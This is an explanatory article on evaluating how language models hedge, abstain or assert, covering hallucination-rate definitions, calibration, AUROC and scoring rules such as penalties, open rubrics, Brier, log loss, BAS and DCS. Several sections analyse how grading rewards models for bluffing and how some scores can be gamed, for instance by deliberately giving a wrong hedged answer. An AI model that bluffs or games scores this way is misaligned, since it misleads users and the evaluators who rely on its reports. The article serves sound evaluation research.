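# Measuring whether language models hedge when they are wrong and assert when they are right

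## What is measured, and the rates that describe it

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer some factual questions incorrectly. Evaluators usually report accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. Accuracy doesn't reflect how the model words its wrong answers, though the wording is often a user's only clue that an answer may be wrong. To measure expressed doubt, an evaluator records whether each answer was right and whether the model marked it as uncertain.

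Suppose four models are asked "What is the capital of Australia?" The first answers "Canberra", the second "Sydney", the third "I think it might be Sydney, but I'm not sure", and the fourth "I don't know". Under accuracy, the first reply gets one point and the other three get none, but those three affect the person asking differently. A student would probably copy the flat "Sydney" straight into an essay, but might look up the hedged "Sydney" first. After "I don't know", the student has to look elsewhere but hasn't been told anything false.

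Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often they give wrong answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini is slightly ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini, with 24% right against 22%. But o4-mini got 75% of the questions wrong and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. *KGHaluBench* (2026) asks models about entities in a knowledge graph. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave a matching description 38.80% of the time, but Llama abstained more often and gave false descriptions in 30.00% of its responses, compared with 58.67% for Gemma.

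### Gold answers, judges and signs of doubt

Marking replies like these requires a gold answer, which the evaluator fixes before the test and treats as true, and a judge to compare the reply with it. The judge may be a person, a matching rule or another language model. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 questions, illustrates its judge's labels with a question about the heating value of coal coke, whose gold answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain without checking a table counts as not attempted. None of the four labels records a hedge, so "28.0" and "I think 28.0" both count as incorrect.

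Grading against a single gold answer only makes sense when a question has a single answer. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three cases, using 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a unique answer. Another has several acceptable answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), so the judge needs the whole list. The third is missing a name or other referent, so the model should ask what the user means.

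How to score a request for clarification is a matter of convention. Goloburda and colleagues score it as correct. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, score it as an abstention, but their two human raters had marked many replies that only asked for the missing information as wrong answers. A later review reclassified 247 replies as abstentions. The raters had agreed on every such reply that both had scored, so a check of agreement alone would have missed the problem.

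Models show doubt in three ways. A model can abstain, giving no answer. It can hedge, giving an answer but marking it as uncertain with words such as "possibly". Or it can state its confidence as a number ("Sydney, 40% confident"), usually because the prompt asks for one. Numbers carry more information than hedges, since an evaluator can use them to rank answers, and can also pick a threshold and treat every answer below it as hedged.

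The opposite of a hedge needs a definition too. It is tempting to keep "confident" for emphatic wording such as "definitely", but models seldom write that way. Among the wrong answers that Sadi and colleagues collected from five open-weight models, only 2.1% were emphatic. Another 73.2% fell into a middle class that took in plain statements along with words like "likely" and "generally". Under the strict reading confident errors almost vanish, and under the loose one they are three quarters of all errors. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, take a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty, and that is the sensible choice, because a reader of the plain sentence "The capital is Sydney" gets no cue to check it. An assertion, then, is any answer without an expression of doubt. (A bare "likely" counts as a hedge on this definition,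 so the middle class of Sadi and colleagues does not map onto it exactly.)

### One hundred questions

Crossing right and wrong with asserted and hedged gives four cells, and abstentions go in a fifth. Here is an invented model that has answered 100 questions:

| | Asserted | Hedged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| All answers | 75 | 15 | 90 |
| Abstained | | | 10 |

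Every rate in common use is one of these counts divided by another.

| Rate | Calculation | Value | Practical question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60/100 | 60% | How much does the model get right? |
| Coverage | 90/100 | 90% | How often does a user get an answer at all? |
| Confident-wrong rate | 21/100 | 21% | How often does a question lead to a false answer with no warning? |
| Selective risk | 30/90 | 33% | Given an answer, how likely is it to be false? |
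| Wrong share of assertions | 21/75 | 28% | How far can a user trust an answer that carries no hedge? |
| Wrong share of hedged answers | 9/15 | 60% | Is a hedged answer worth checking? |
| Asserted share of wrong answers | 21/30 | 70% | How many of the errors come without a warning? |
| Hedge-when-wrong rate | 9/30 | 30% | How many of the errors do the hedges catch? |
| Hedge-when-right rate | 6/60 | 10% | How often does a hedge cast doubt on a good answer? |
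| Wrong share of everything not answered correctly | 30/40 | 75% | When the model lacks the right answer, how often does it give a wrong one instead of abstaining? |

When this model hedges, it is usually wrong (60%), but it doesn't hedge on 21 of its 30 errors. Checking the hedged answers is therefore worthwhile, but a user who trusts the rest will still believe 21 false answers. These invented figures are close to measured ones. Sadi and colleagues found hedges on 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%.

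Some of these rates depend heavily on how hard the questions are. If the same model answers 90 questions from an easier set, gets only 9 wrong, and still hedges on 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, it hedges about 2.7 wrong answers and 8.1 right ones. A hedged answer is then wrong 25% of the time instead of 60%, simply because the model makes fewer errors. The 25% is the useful figure for someone deciding whether to check an answer. For comparing two models tested on different questions, the hedge-when-wrong and hedge-when-right rates are better, because a change in the share of errors doesn't by itself change them, though they can still move if the new questions are of a different kind.

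None of these rates is enough alone. Selective risk falls when a model abstains on whatever it finds hard, so *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) insists that accuracy on answered questions be reported with coverage. If the model in the example abstained wherever it now hedges, selective risk would drop from 33% to 28%, but the model would give 6 fewer right answers and coverage would fall to 75%. The confident-wrong rate is even easier to lower. It falls to zero if a model puts "I might be mistaken, but" in front of all 90 answers, or if it never answers anything. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, point out that uniform hedging gives no signal about any particular answer. Uniform hedging raises the hedge-when-right rate to 100%, and never answering lowers coverage to zero, so a report of the confident-wrong rate should include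 at least those two measures.

### A "hallucination rate" needs its denominator

Published evaluations rarely use the names in the table. They tend to report a "hallucination rate", which for the model in the example could be 30%, 33% or 75%, depending on the definition. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 divides wrong answers by all questions, which would give 30%. *HalluLens* (2025) divides them by the questions the model did not refuse, which gives 33%. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in healthcare assistants, counts refusals as incorrect and divides wrong answers by the total of wrong answers and refusals, which gives 75%. *AA-Omniscience* uses nearly the same denominator but adds partially correct answers to it. A researcher who does not count hedged errors as hallucinations would include only the 21 asserted errors and report 21%.

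Many researchers support that last position, but fewer follow it in their work. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five major conferences, and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 said that hallucination should be kept apart from expressed uncertainty, and 4 said their own work had done so. The OpenAI post is also inconsistent. It defines hallucinations as cases where a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true", but its table has only three outcomes (right, wrong and abstained) and treats the share of wrong answers as the hallucination rate, however those answers are worded.

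The choice of denominator can change the conclusion drawn from an error rate. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 75% of all questions incorrectly, almost three times the 26% for the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. Among only the questions each model answered, the error rates were 76% and 54%. gpt-5-thinking-mini avoided many errors by abstaining, but it was still wrong more often than right when it answered.

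In an experiment by Sadi and colleagues, the two rates moved in opposite directions. They asked models each of 142 questions once in full and once with the main referent removed, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Selective risk, the share of answers that were wrong, rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. Wrong answers as a share of all prompts fell from 38.5% to 34.5%, because the models asked for clarification or refused on a third of the shortened questions. Someone who saw only the share of all prompts would think the missing information did no harm.

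For long answers, evaluators also have to choose between counting false claims and counting responses that contain one. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 card, plots both on one axis labelled "Hallucination Rate". It shows o3 doing slightly better than GPT-4o on the share of claims that are incorrect (12.7% against 12.9%), but worse on the share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim (22.0% against 20.6%).

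Readers who see such a number without its definition will often mistake it for the share of answers that are false. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a 91% hallucination rate for that model on *AA-Omniscience* and warned that this does not mean 91% of its answers are false. If a model had the invented model's 60% accuracy and gave no partially correct answers, a 91% rate would mean that it answered about 36% of all questions wrongly.

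### Calibration and discrimination

When a model states a probability for each answer, an evaluator can measure both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy, so about 70% of the answers given 70% confidence should be right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues show that a model can be perfectly calibrated without discriminating at all. Their example is a model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. A user with time to check only 40 of 100 such answers can only choose them at random, and will find about 16 of the 40 errors.

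Another model is also right on 60 answers out of 100, but it assigns 90% confidence to 50 answers (45 are right) and 30% to the other 50 (15 are right). It is just as well calibrated, and a user who uses the 40 checks on answers marked 30% will find about 28 errors. Conversely, a model that assigns 99% whenever it is right and 95% whenever it is wrong is badly overconfident, but anyone who knows this pattern can pick out every error.

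The usual summary of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. The model that always gives 60% confidence scores 0.5, which is no better than chance. The model that gives either 90% or 30% scores about 0.81, and the overconfident model scores a perfect 1.

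Hedges fit the same scheme, with only two levels of confidence. When each answer is either hedged or asserted, AUROC equals 0.5 plus half the difference between the hedge-when-wrong and hedge-when-right rates. In the 100-question example, that is 0.5 + (0.30 − 0.10)/2 = 0.60. The same formula gives 0.57 for the rates Sadi and colleagues measured, and they report 0.56 for their three-level code. Hedging was a weak signal of error in their data, even though hedged answers were wrong much more often than unhedged ones, because most errors carried no hedge and AUROC includes those too.

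Confidence scores do better than that, but perhaps not well enough. Across studies of realistic factual questions, Yona and colleagues find AUROC mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulate a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To bring its error rate down to 5% by abstaining on the least confident answers, the model has to discard 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss is still about 28%, and it becomes negligible only from about 0.95. The exact percentages depend on how the simulated confidence is spread, but a well-calibrated model can clearly still lose many right answers by abstaining. They recommend plotting the whole curve of right answers lost against errors avoided, since a model with a respectable AUROC can still lose many right answers at the error rate a user needs.

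### Tracking the truth and reporting internal uncertainty

A hedge can be judged by whether the answer is wrong, as it has been so far, or by whether it reflects how uncertain the model itself is. Yona and colleagues call the second standard faithful uncertainty, and they define a model's uncertainty about an answer as how likely it is to give a conflicting answer if asked again.

The same reply can do well by one standard and badly by the other. If a model asserts "Sydney" on all 20 runs, its wording matches its internal state perfectly, but every reply is a confident error. Another model might answer "Canberra" on 11 runs and "Sydney" on 9, and assert "Canberra" on the one run the judge sees. That reply falls in the best cell of the grid when scored against the gold answer, but it greatly overstates the model's internal certainty.

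*MetaFaith* (2025) turns the internal standard into a score. It splits a response into claims and gives each claim two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how decisively the response states it and one for the model's internal confidence in it. The score is 1 minus the average gap between the two numbers. The paper's example is "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", which contains one flat claim and one hedged claim. If the wording were rated 1.0 and 0.6 and the internal confidence were 1.0 and 0.9, the gaps would be 0 and 0.3 and the score would be 0.85. The response would lose points because it hedges the birth year more than the model's internal confidence warrants. The score does not depend on whether the claims are true.

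The main argument for the internal standard is that models could meet it. To hedge on exactly the wrong answers, a model would have to separate its errors from its knowledge, and Yona and colleagues doubt that models have enough information to do this well. To report its own uncertainty, a model only has to match its wording to its existing internal confidence. A model that does this will still make "honest mistakes", where it is internally confident but wrong, and they see no way to fix these except by giving the model more knowledge.

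For a user deciding what to check, though, an honest mistake is as bad as any other confident error. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), which trains models to the internal standard, concedes that training on correctness is valuable where people need usable estimates of risk, but objects that it may replace the model's original beliefs.

Internal uncertainty can also be high when there is no risk of error. A model asked for an example of a desert animal may name a camel on one run and a scorpion on the next. Both answers are right, but Goloburda and colleagues observe that many methods based on disagreement between runs will count this as uncertainty. Yona and colleagues restrict their proposal to factual questions with a clear answer, which excludes most such cases.

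The two checks also require different data. An evaluator needs only a reply and a gold answer to place the reply in the grid, and a few hundred such replies show whether the model hedges more often when it is wrong. Checking the wording against the model's internal state doesn't require a gold answer, but it does require repeated runs of the same question or the probabilities the model assigns to its own words.

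## Theory: which scores reward honest uncertainty

Developers compare models by their benchmark scores and keep the versions that score well. Some also use the scores as rewards in training. Both practices tend to make replies that earn points more common, so it matters which replies earn the most points. We can find out by calculating the expected score of each possible reply when the model's best answer has probability p of being right. A good score has its highest expected value for the honest reply, whatever p is.

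### Guessing under right-or-wrong grading

Accuracy gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a guess has probability p of being right, its expected score is p, so guessing scores better on average than "I don't know" whenever p is above zero. For example, if a model has no information about someone's birthday, naming a random date has an expected score of 1/365.

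These small amounts add up over a whole test. A model that knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and abstains on the other 40 has an accuracy of 60%. A copy that guesses on those 40, with a 10% chance of being right each time, will get about 4 of them right, which raises its accuracy to about 64%. The copy ranks higher, although it gives about 36 false answers and the original gives none.

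Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that if a grader gives every reply either 0 or 1 and always gives abstentions 0, some answer has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the model believes. Every such grader accepts at least one answer, and the number of plausible answers is finite, so at least one of them has some chance of earning the point. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so it also covers models that can search the web. A model whose search finds nothing useful still has a higher expected score if it guesses than if it abstains.

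The same paper, published in *Nature*, also explains why models have gaps to guess about in the first place. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word of a huge collection of text, and Kalai and colleagues show that this leads to errors even if the text contains none. They turn the model into a classifier, which labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and test it on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. They then prove that

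error rate of the model ≥ 2 × error rate of the classifier − V/E − δ

where V/E is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones, and δ is a measure of miscalibration. Both corrections are usually small. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for one right date, and pretraining pushes δ towards zero. So if valid and false statements are hard to tell apart, the model must make many errors.

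Birthdays are hard in this way because no pattern in the text predicts them. For such facts, the paper derives a simpler bound: a pretrained model's hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of them. But this bound applies only to pretrained models. As the paper's 2025 OpenAI preprint points out, a program with a fixed table of answers that replies "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Later training could therefore teach a model to abstain, and the paper attributes models' continued bluffing to the way they are graded.

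To see how common right-or-wrong grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards, as they stood in June 2025. Nine give no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, where models repair software and a broken repair scores the same as an admission of uncertainty. The tenth is WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help with the problem gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so a bluff can still score higher than an admission of uncertainty.

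Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and the same organisations publish other measures. HELM, which runs one of the four leaderboards, includes a bias test where "I don't know" is often the right answer, and Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy. But leaderboards rank models by accuracy. Kalai and colleagues conclude that extra hallucination benchmarks won't help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing. That seems right about the incentive, though the proof can't show how much of the bluffing in current models that incentive causes.

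### Penalties and thresholds

The usual remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, then answering has an expected score of p − L(1 − p). This is above zero only if

p > L/(1 + L)

With L = 1, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. L = 3 raises the threshold to 75% and L = 9 to 90%. Ordinary accuracy is the case L = 0, where the threshold is zero.

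Setting L = 1 reverses the ranking of the two models in the example. The model that abstains still has 60 points, but the one that guesses now has 64 − 36 = 28. Any penalty above 1/9 of a point would reverse the ranking, because the guessing model's guesses have only a 10% chance of being right.

School exams have long used such penalties, including the SAT in earlier years, and AA-Omniscience uses L = 1. An evaluator who wants to avoid negative scores can instead give 1 point for a right answer, t for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. If t = L/(1 + L), this is the same score on a different scale (subtract t, then divide by 1 − t), so it rewards the same replies and produces the same ranking. The OpenAI preprint pairs a threshold of 75% with a penalty of 2, which looks like a slip because its own formula, t/(1 − t), gives 3. A penalty of 2 would set the threshold at 67%.

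### Telling the model the penalty

A model can't adjust to a penalty it hasn't been given. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", where the prompt explains the scoring. A question might end with a note that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns 0. The same question might instead end with a note that only right answers count, so the model should make its best guess. The evaluator can then check whether the model abstains more when the penalty for errors is larger.

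Their rerun of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA shows why this is useful. With no scoring instructions, o4-mini was more accurate, at 20.6% against 16.0%, but GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the questions. When the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini abstained on only 1.5% and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, while o4-mini got 20.2%, so o4-mini's original lead came from guessing more often.

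In the main experiment, Kalai and colleagues tested whether a developer would gain by adding a simple check against hallucination. The model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The researchers ran four models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, with and without the check. Each cell below gives the score without the check, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | L = 1, scoring not stated | L = 1, scoring stated |
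|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The difference between the first two columns is the share of wrong answers. With the check, GPT-5's share falls from about 44% to about 14%, and its accuracy falls by 7 points. Most users would probably accept that trade, but a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models.

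With a penalty of 1, the check helps every model, even when the prompt doesn't mention the penalty. Stating the penalty in the prompt also helps without the check, because models can adapt to it. Grok 4, for example, went from 0.02 to 0.22.

Kalai and colleagues also report that, with the scoring stated, the check helps when L = 0. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because abstaining is pointless at L = 0 and they replaced the check with a different technique, a prompt that picks the better of the two answers. It would be surprising if a second attempt never helped.

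Someone still has to choose the penalty in an open rubric, and errors range from inventing the meaning of an acronym, which does little harm, to inventing the capacity of a lift, which could kill someone. The OpenAI preprint says that matching the penalty to real harm is impractical, but argues that the exact value matters less once the prompt states it. An evaluator could pick thresholds at random, because a model that adapts well could be the best at every threshold. If the penalty is unstated, no single model will be best in general.

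Stating the scoring answers the complaint that the grading is unfair, but the ranking of models can still change with the penalty, L. GPT-5 was slightly ahead of Grok 4 at L = 0 (0.50 against 0.49) and behind it at L = 1 (0.18 against 0.22). The authors warn that they did not design the experiment to compare models, but the choice of L could determine which of two close models ranks higher. Reporting results at several penalties avoids this problem.

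Models follow the instruction up to a point. Kalai and colleagues found that, with one exception, models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. At L = 3 and L = 9, however, all four models had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better to abstain on every question. Kalai and colleagues see finding such overconfidence as one of the purposes of the test.

The preprint calls the ideal "behavioral calibration", and an evaluator can check it without asking the model for a probability. If a model follows a 75% threshold, at least 75% of its answers should be right. If the threshold drops to 50%, the additional questions it now answers should be right between 50% and 75% of the time.

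The strongest objection to open rubrics is that real users rarely state a threshold, so a model could follow every stated rubric and still bluff in ordinary conversation. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rubric are closer to real use. They suggest that such tests could use penalties suited to each context, though assessing the different harms would be hard. Open rubrics are good evidence of whether a model can hold back doubtful answers when told to, but measuring its default behaviour requires a separate test with ordinary prompts.

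### Scoring hedged answers

All of this leaves out hedged answers. Kalai and colleagues call their three categories (correct, incorrect and abstained) deliberately simple and say that it would be desirable to adapt evaluations to phrases such as "I would guess". The same kind of calculation works for hedges. Keep 1 point for a right assertion, −L for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, and let a hedged answer earn h points if it is right and lose g points if it is wrong. Normally h is below 1 and g is below L, so a hedge lowers the stakes both ways. The expected scores are:

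- assertion: p − L(1 − p)
- hedged answer: hp − g(1 − p)
- abstention: 0

Hedging beats abstaining when hp is greater than g(1 − p), which rearranges to

p > g/(g + h)

Asserting beats hedging when (1 − h)p is greater than (L − g)(1 − p), or

p > (L − g)/((L − g) + (1 − h))

With L = 3 and h = g = 0.5, these thresholds are 50% and 83%. The model should abstain below 50%, hedge from 50% to 83% and assert above that. One value of p from each range shows how the scores compare:

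| Chance of being right | Assert | Hedge | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −1.8 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 70% | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

Hedging is worth including as an option only if it is the best choice for some range of p. This requires g to be less than hL, meaning that a hedge shrinks the penalty by a larger proportion than it shrinks the reward. If L = 3 and h = 0.5, for example, the range disappears when a hedged error loses 1.5 points or more. The model should then abstain when p is below 75% and assert when p is above 75%.

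The invented model from the previous section was asked 100 questions. It made 54 right and 21 wrong assertions, gave 6 right and 9 wrong hedged answers, and abstained on 10. With L = 3 and h = g = 0.5, it scores 54 − 63 + 3 − 4.5 = −10.5, so it would do better to abstain on every question. It expresses too little doubt. Its assertions are right 72% of the time, which is high enough to justify hedging but not asserting. Its hedged answers are right only 40% of the time, so it should abstain on those. With the same knowledge, it would score 27 − 10.5 = 16.5 if it hedged the 75 answers it now asserts and abstained on the 15 it now hedges.

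The values of h and g should depend on how readers respond to a hedge. If they check every hedged answer, a hedged error wastes only some of their time, and g can be small. If they ignore the hedge, the error does as much harm as an asserted one, and g should be close to L.

If h = 1 and g = 0, so that a hedged answer gets full credit if right and no penalty if wrong, a model does best to hedge everything. Hedging has an expected score of p, while asserting has p − L(1 − p), so hedging is better than asserting for every p below 100% and better than abstaining for every p above zero. The model's score is then just its accuracy again. Even with some penalty for hedged errors, the threshold for asserting stays at 100% as long as h = 1 and g is less than L.

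The labels in AA-Omniscience ignore hedges, which amounts to setting h = 1 and g = L. Hedging therefore does not change a model's score.

### Rewarding agreement between hedges and errors

A simpler score gives one point for each answer that is asserted and right or hedged and wrong, because in both cases the wording gives the reader the appropriate signal. But this score is easy to exploit. The invented model above gets 54 + 9 = 63 points out of 100, while a model that gets every answer wrong and hedges every time gets all 100.

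Cheating can also raise the expected score of an honest model that is fairly knowledgeable. Suppose a model is 70% sure that the capital of Australia is Canberra. Asserting "Canberra" has an expected score of 0.7, and hedging it has an expected score of 0.3. Answering "possibly Vienna" is guaranteed to earn a point, because the answer is wrong and hedged. Unless the model is completely certain of an answer, its best strategy is to give a wrong answer on purpose and hedge it.

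The flaw is that a hedged answer scores more when wrong than when right. To avoid this, a score must always give more credit to a right answer than to a wrong one with the same wording. The scheme with h and g does this, since h is positive and a hedged error loses g. An evaluator can still count both good cells of the grid, but should report them as separate rates alongside accuracy. Uniform hedging then raises the hedge-when-right rate, and deliberate mistakes lower accuracy.

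### Scores for stated confidence

When a model states its confidence as a number instead of a hedge, the evaluator can use a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the model reports the probability it actually holds. The best known is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for weather forecasts. If s is that confidence, and Z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score for that answer is (s − Z)², and lower scores are better.

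The proof that it is proper takes only a few lines. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s²

Multiplying out gives s² − 2ps + p, which equals

(s − p)² + p(1 − p)

If a model's actual confidence in an answer is p and it states s, its expected Brier score is (s − p)² + p(1 − p), where lower is better. The stated confidence affects only the first term, which is zero when s = p and positive otherwise, so the expected score is lowest only when the model reports its actual confidence. For a model that is 70% sure, the expected score is 0.21 if it reports 70% and 0.30 if it reports 100%.

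The log score, or log loss, is also proper. It equals −ln s for a right answer and −ln(1 − s) for a wrong one, and again lower is better. In practice, it differs from the Brier score in how it treats extreme errors. The Brier score never exceeds 1, so a wrong answer at 99% confidence scores almost the same (0.98) as one at 99.99% (1.00). The log score doubles between those two answers, from 4.6 to 9.2, and is infinite for a wrong answer at 100%.

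A score that looks fair at first sight can fail this test. In the benchmark that Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, built from 200 reasoning and mathematics questions, models face challenges such as "Are you sure?" and also give a numeric confidence. A natural way to score such numbers would be to add x points for a right answer given with confidence x, and subtract x points for a wrong one. The expected score is then

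xp − x(1 − p) = x(2p − 1)

This is a straight line in x, so the best report is 100% when p is above 50% and 0% when p is below 50%. A model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.12 if it honestly reports 60% and 0.20 if it claims to be certain. The linear score therefore rewards extreme reports, and the best reports would show only whether p was above or below 50%. Averaging the gap between confidence and result, |s − Z|, creates the same incentive.

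A proper score rewards a model for reporting its true confidence in a given answer, but the model also chooses the answer. If it reports its true confidence p, its expected Brier score is p(1 − p), which is zero when the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong. A model that is 60% sure of "Canberra" has an expected score of 0.24 for that answer, but it can get a perfect 0 by answering "Vienna" with 0% confidence. The log score has the same problem, which is the "possibly Vienna" problem again, so neither score can replace a measure of accuracy. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about calibration error, which is zero for a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence.

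### The Behavioral Alignment Score

*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for stated confidence, the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS), that closes this loophole, though the paper doesn't present it that way. The score starts from the penalty threshold. For any threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) and an abstention earns 0. The model gives an answer and a confidence s, and the evaluator counts the answer if s is at least t and treats it as an abstention otherwise. BAS is the average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

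Only thresholds up to s contribute, since the answer is withheld above that. For a right answer, the average is the integral of 1 from 0 to s, which is s. For a wrong answer it is the integral of −t/(1 − t), which gives

s + ln(1 − s)

Higher scores are better. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.90 points. A wrong answer loses 0.19 points at 50% confidence, 1.40 at 90% and 3.62 at 99%.

The expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s). Its slope in s is 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − s), which is positive when s is below p, zero at s = p and negative above. Honest confidence (s = p) is therefore the unique optimum, so BAS is a proper scoring rule. The expected score at this optimum is p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which rises steadily from 0 when the answer is certainly wrong to 1 when it is certainly right. The model therefore does best to give its most probable answer and state its real confidence in it.

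The table compares the expected scores of a model that is 60% sure of its best answer and can also give an answer it knows to be wrong.

| Score | Best answer, "60%" | Best answer, "99%" | Known wrong answer, "0%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Log (lower is better) | 0.67 | 1.85 | 0 |
| Linear (higher is better) | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0 |
| BAS (higher is better) | 0.23 | −0.85 | 0 |

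BAS is the only score that ranks the honest best answer first among the three replies. Wu and colleagues emphasise a related difference, that BAS penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. Suppose one model reports 99.9% confidence in two answers and another reports 0.1% in both, and each gets one right. The two models have equal Brier scores and equal log scores, but the first has a BAS of −2.45. The second has a BAS of almost exactly 0, because it is useless but nobody would act on its errors.

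BAS also avoids the question of who sets the penalty by averaging over all penalties, but how to weight them is still a choice. Weighting every threshold equally puts half the weight on penalties above 1 and a tenth on penalties above 9. For uses where errors are more dangerous, Wu and colleagues provide a version with more weight on high thresholds and prove that it stays proper. Under their heaviest weighting, DeepSeek-R1's score on SimpleQA falls from −0.48 to −0.93.

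They tested twelve models on three sets of questions, asking for an answer and a confidence level together. Every model had a positive BAS on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical test, and a negative BAS on SimpleQA, ranging from −0.48 for DeepSeek-R1 to −3.86 for GPT-4o-mini. Always reporting 0% confidence would have scored 0, so on SimpleQA, averaged evenly across the range of thresholds, ignoring these models would have been better than acting on their stated confidence. The result may not hold for newer models.

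More accurate models generally had better scores, but on SimpleQA, GPT-oss had a much better BAS than Llama 3.3 (−0.66 against −2.97) despite being right less often (12.0% against 19.4%). Mistral Medium also had a better BAS (−1.26) than Llama 3.3, although the two had nearly the same accuracy, calibration error and ranking of answers by confidence. Llama 3.3 gave far more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 100% than Mistral Medium did.

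Differences of this size depend partly on the cap placed on confidence. A wrong answer at 100% confidence would score minus infinity, so Wu and colleagues cap confidence at 99.99%, which limits the loss to about 8.2 points. A cap of 99.9% would limit it to 5.9. The choice of cap therefore has a large effect on the final score of a model that often claims to be certain. Wu and colleagues also found that BAS and log loss were highly correlated across their tests, because current models are far more often overconfident than underconfident. An evaluator who already reports log loss and accuracy may learn little more from BAS about which model is better, though its zero point makes the result easier to interpret.

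A BAS near zero isn't necessarily a success either. Wu and colleagues corrected the models' stated confidence using their accuracy on a separate set of 1,000 questions, which raised Llama 3.3's score from −2.97 to 0.02. But a model that was right 19.4% of the time and reported 19.4% confidence for every answer would also score about 0.02. The correction removed the overconfidence, but the corrected confidence was hardly better than a constant at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

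BAS also only simulates abstention. The evaluator applies the thresholds to the model's reported confidence, while in an open-rubric test the model itself decides whether to answer. A model could report sensible confidence and still answer every question.

### The Distributional Correctness Score

BAS uses one number per answer, so it can't show where the rest of the model's probability goes. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, gives an example in which two models both put 40% on the right option of a multiple-choice question. One puts nearly all the rest on wrong options, and the other puts 39% on "I don't know". Burns considers the first more dangerous, and designed the Distributional Correctness Score (DCS) to separate them:

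DCS = (c × P(right) − w × P(wrong)) × (1 − P(I don't know))

P(wrong) is the total probability on all wrong options, and c and w are weights, normally both 1. With those weights, the score runs from −1 for full confidence in a wrong option to 1 for full confidence in the right one, and complete abstention scores 0. In the example, the first model has 59% on wrong options and 1% on "I don't know", so it scores (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99 = −0.19. The second has 21% on wrong options and 39% on "I don't know", so it scores (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61 = 0.12.

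The weights work like the penalty L. A model that must either commit fully or abstain gets a higher expected score by answering when p is above w/(c + w). With c = 1 and w = 3, that threshold is 75%, the same as for L = 3.

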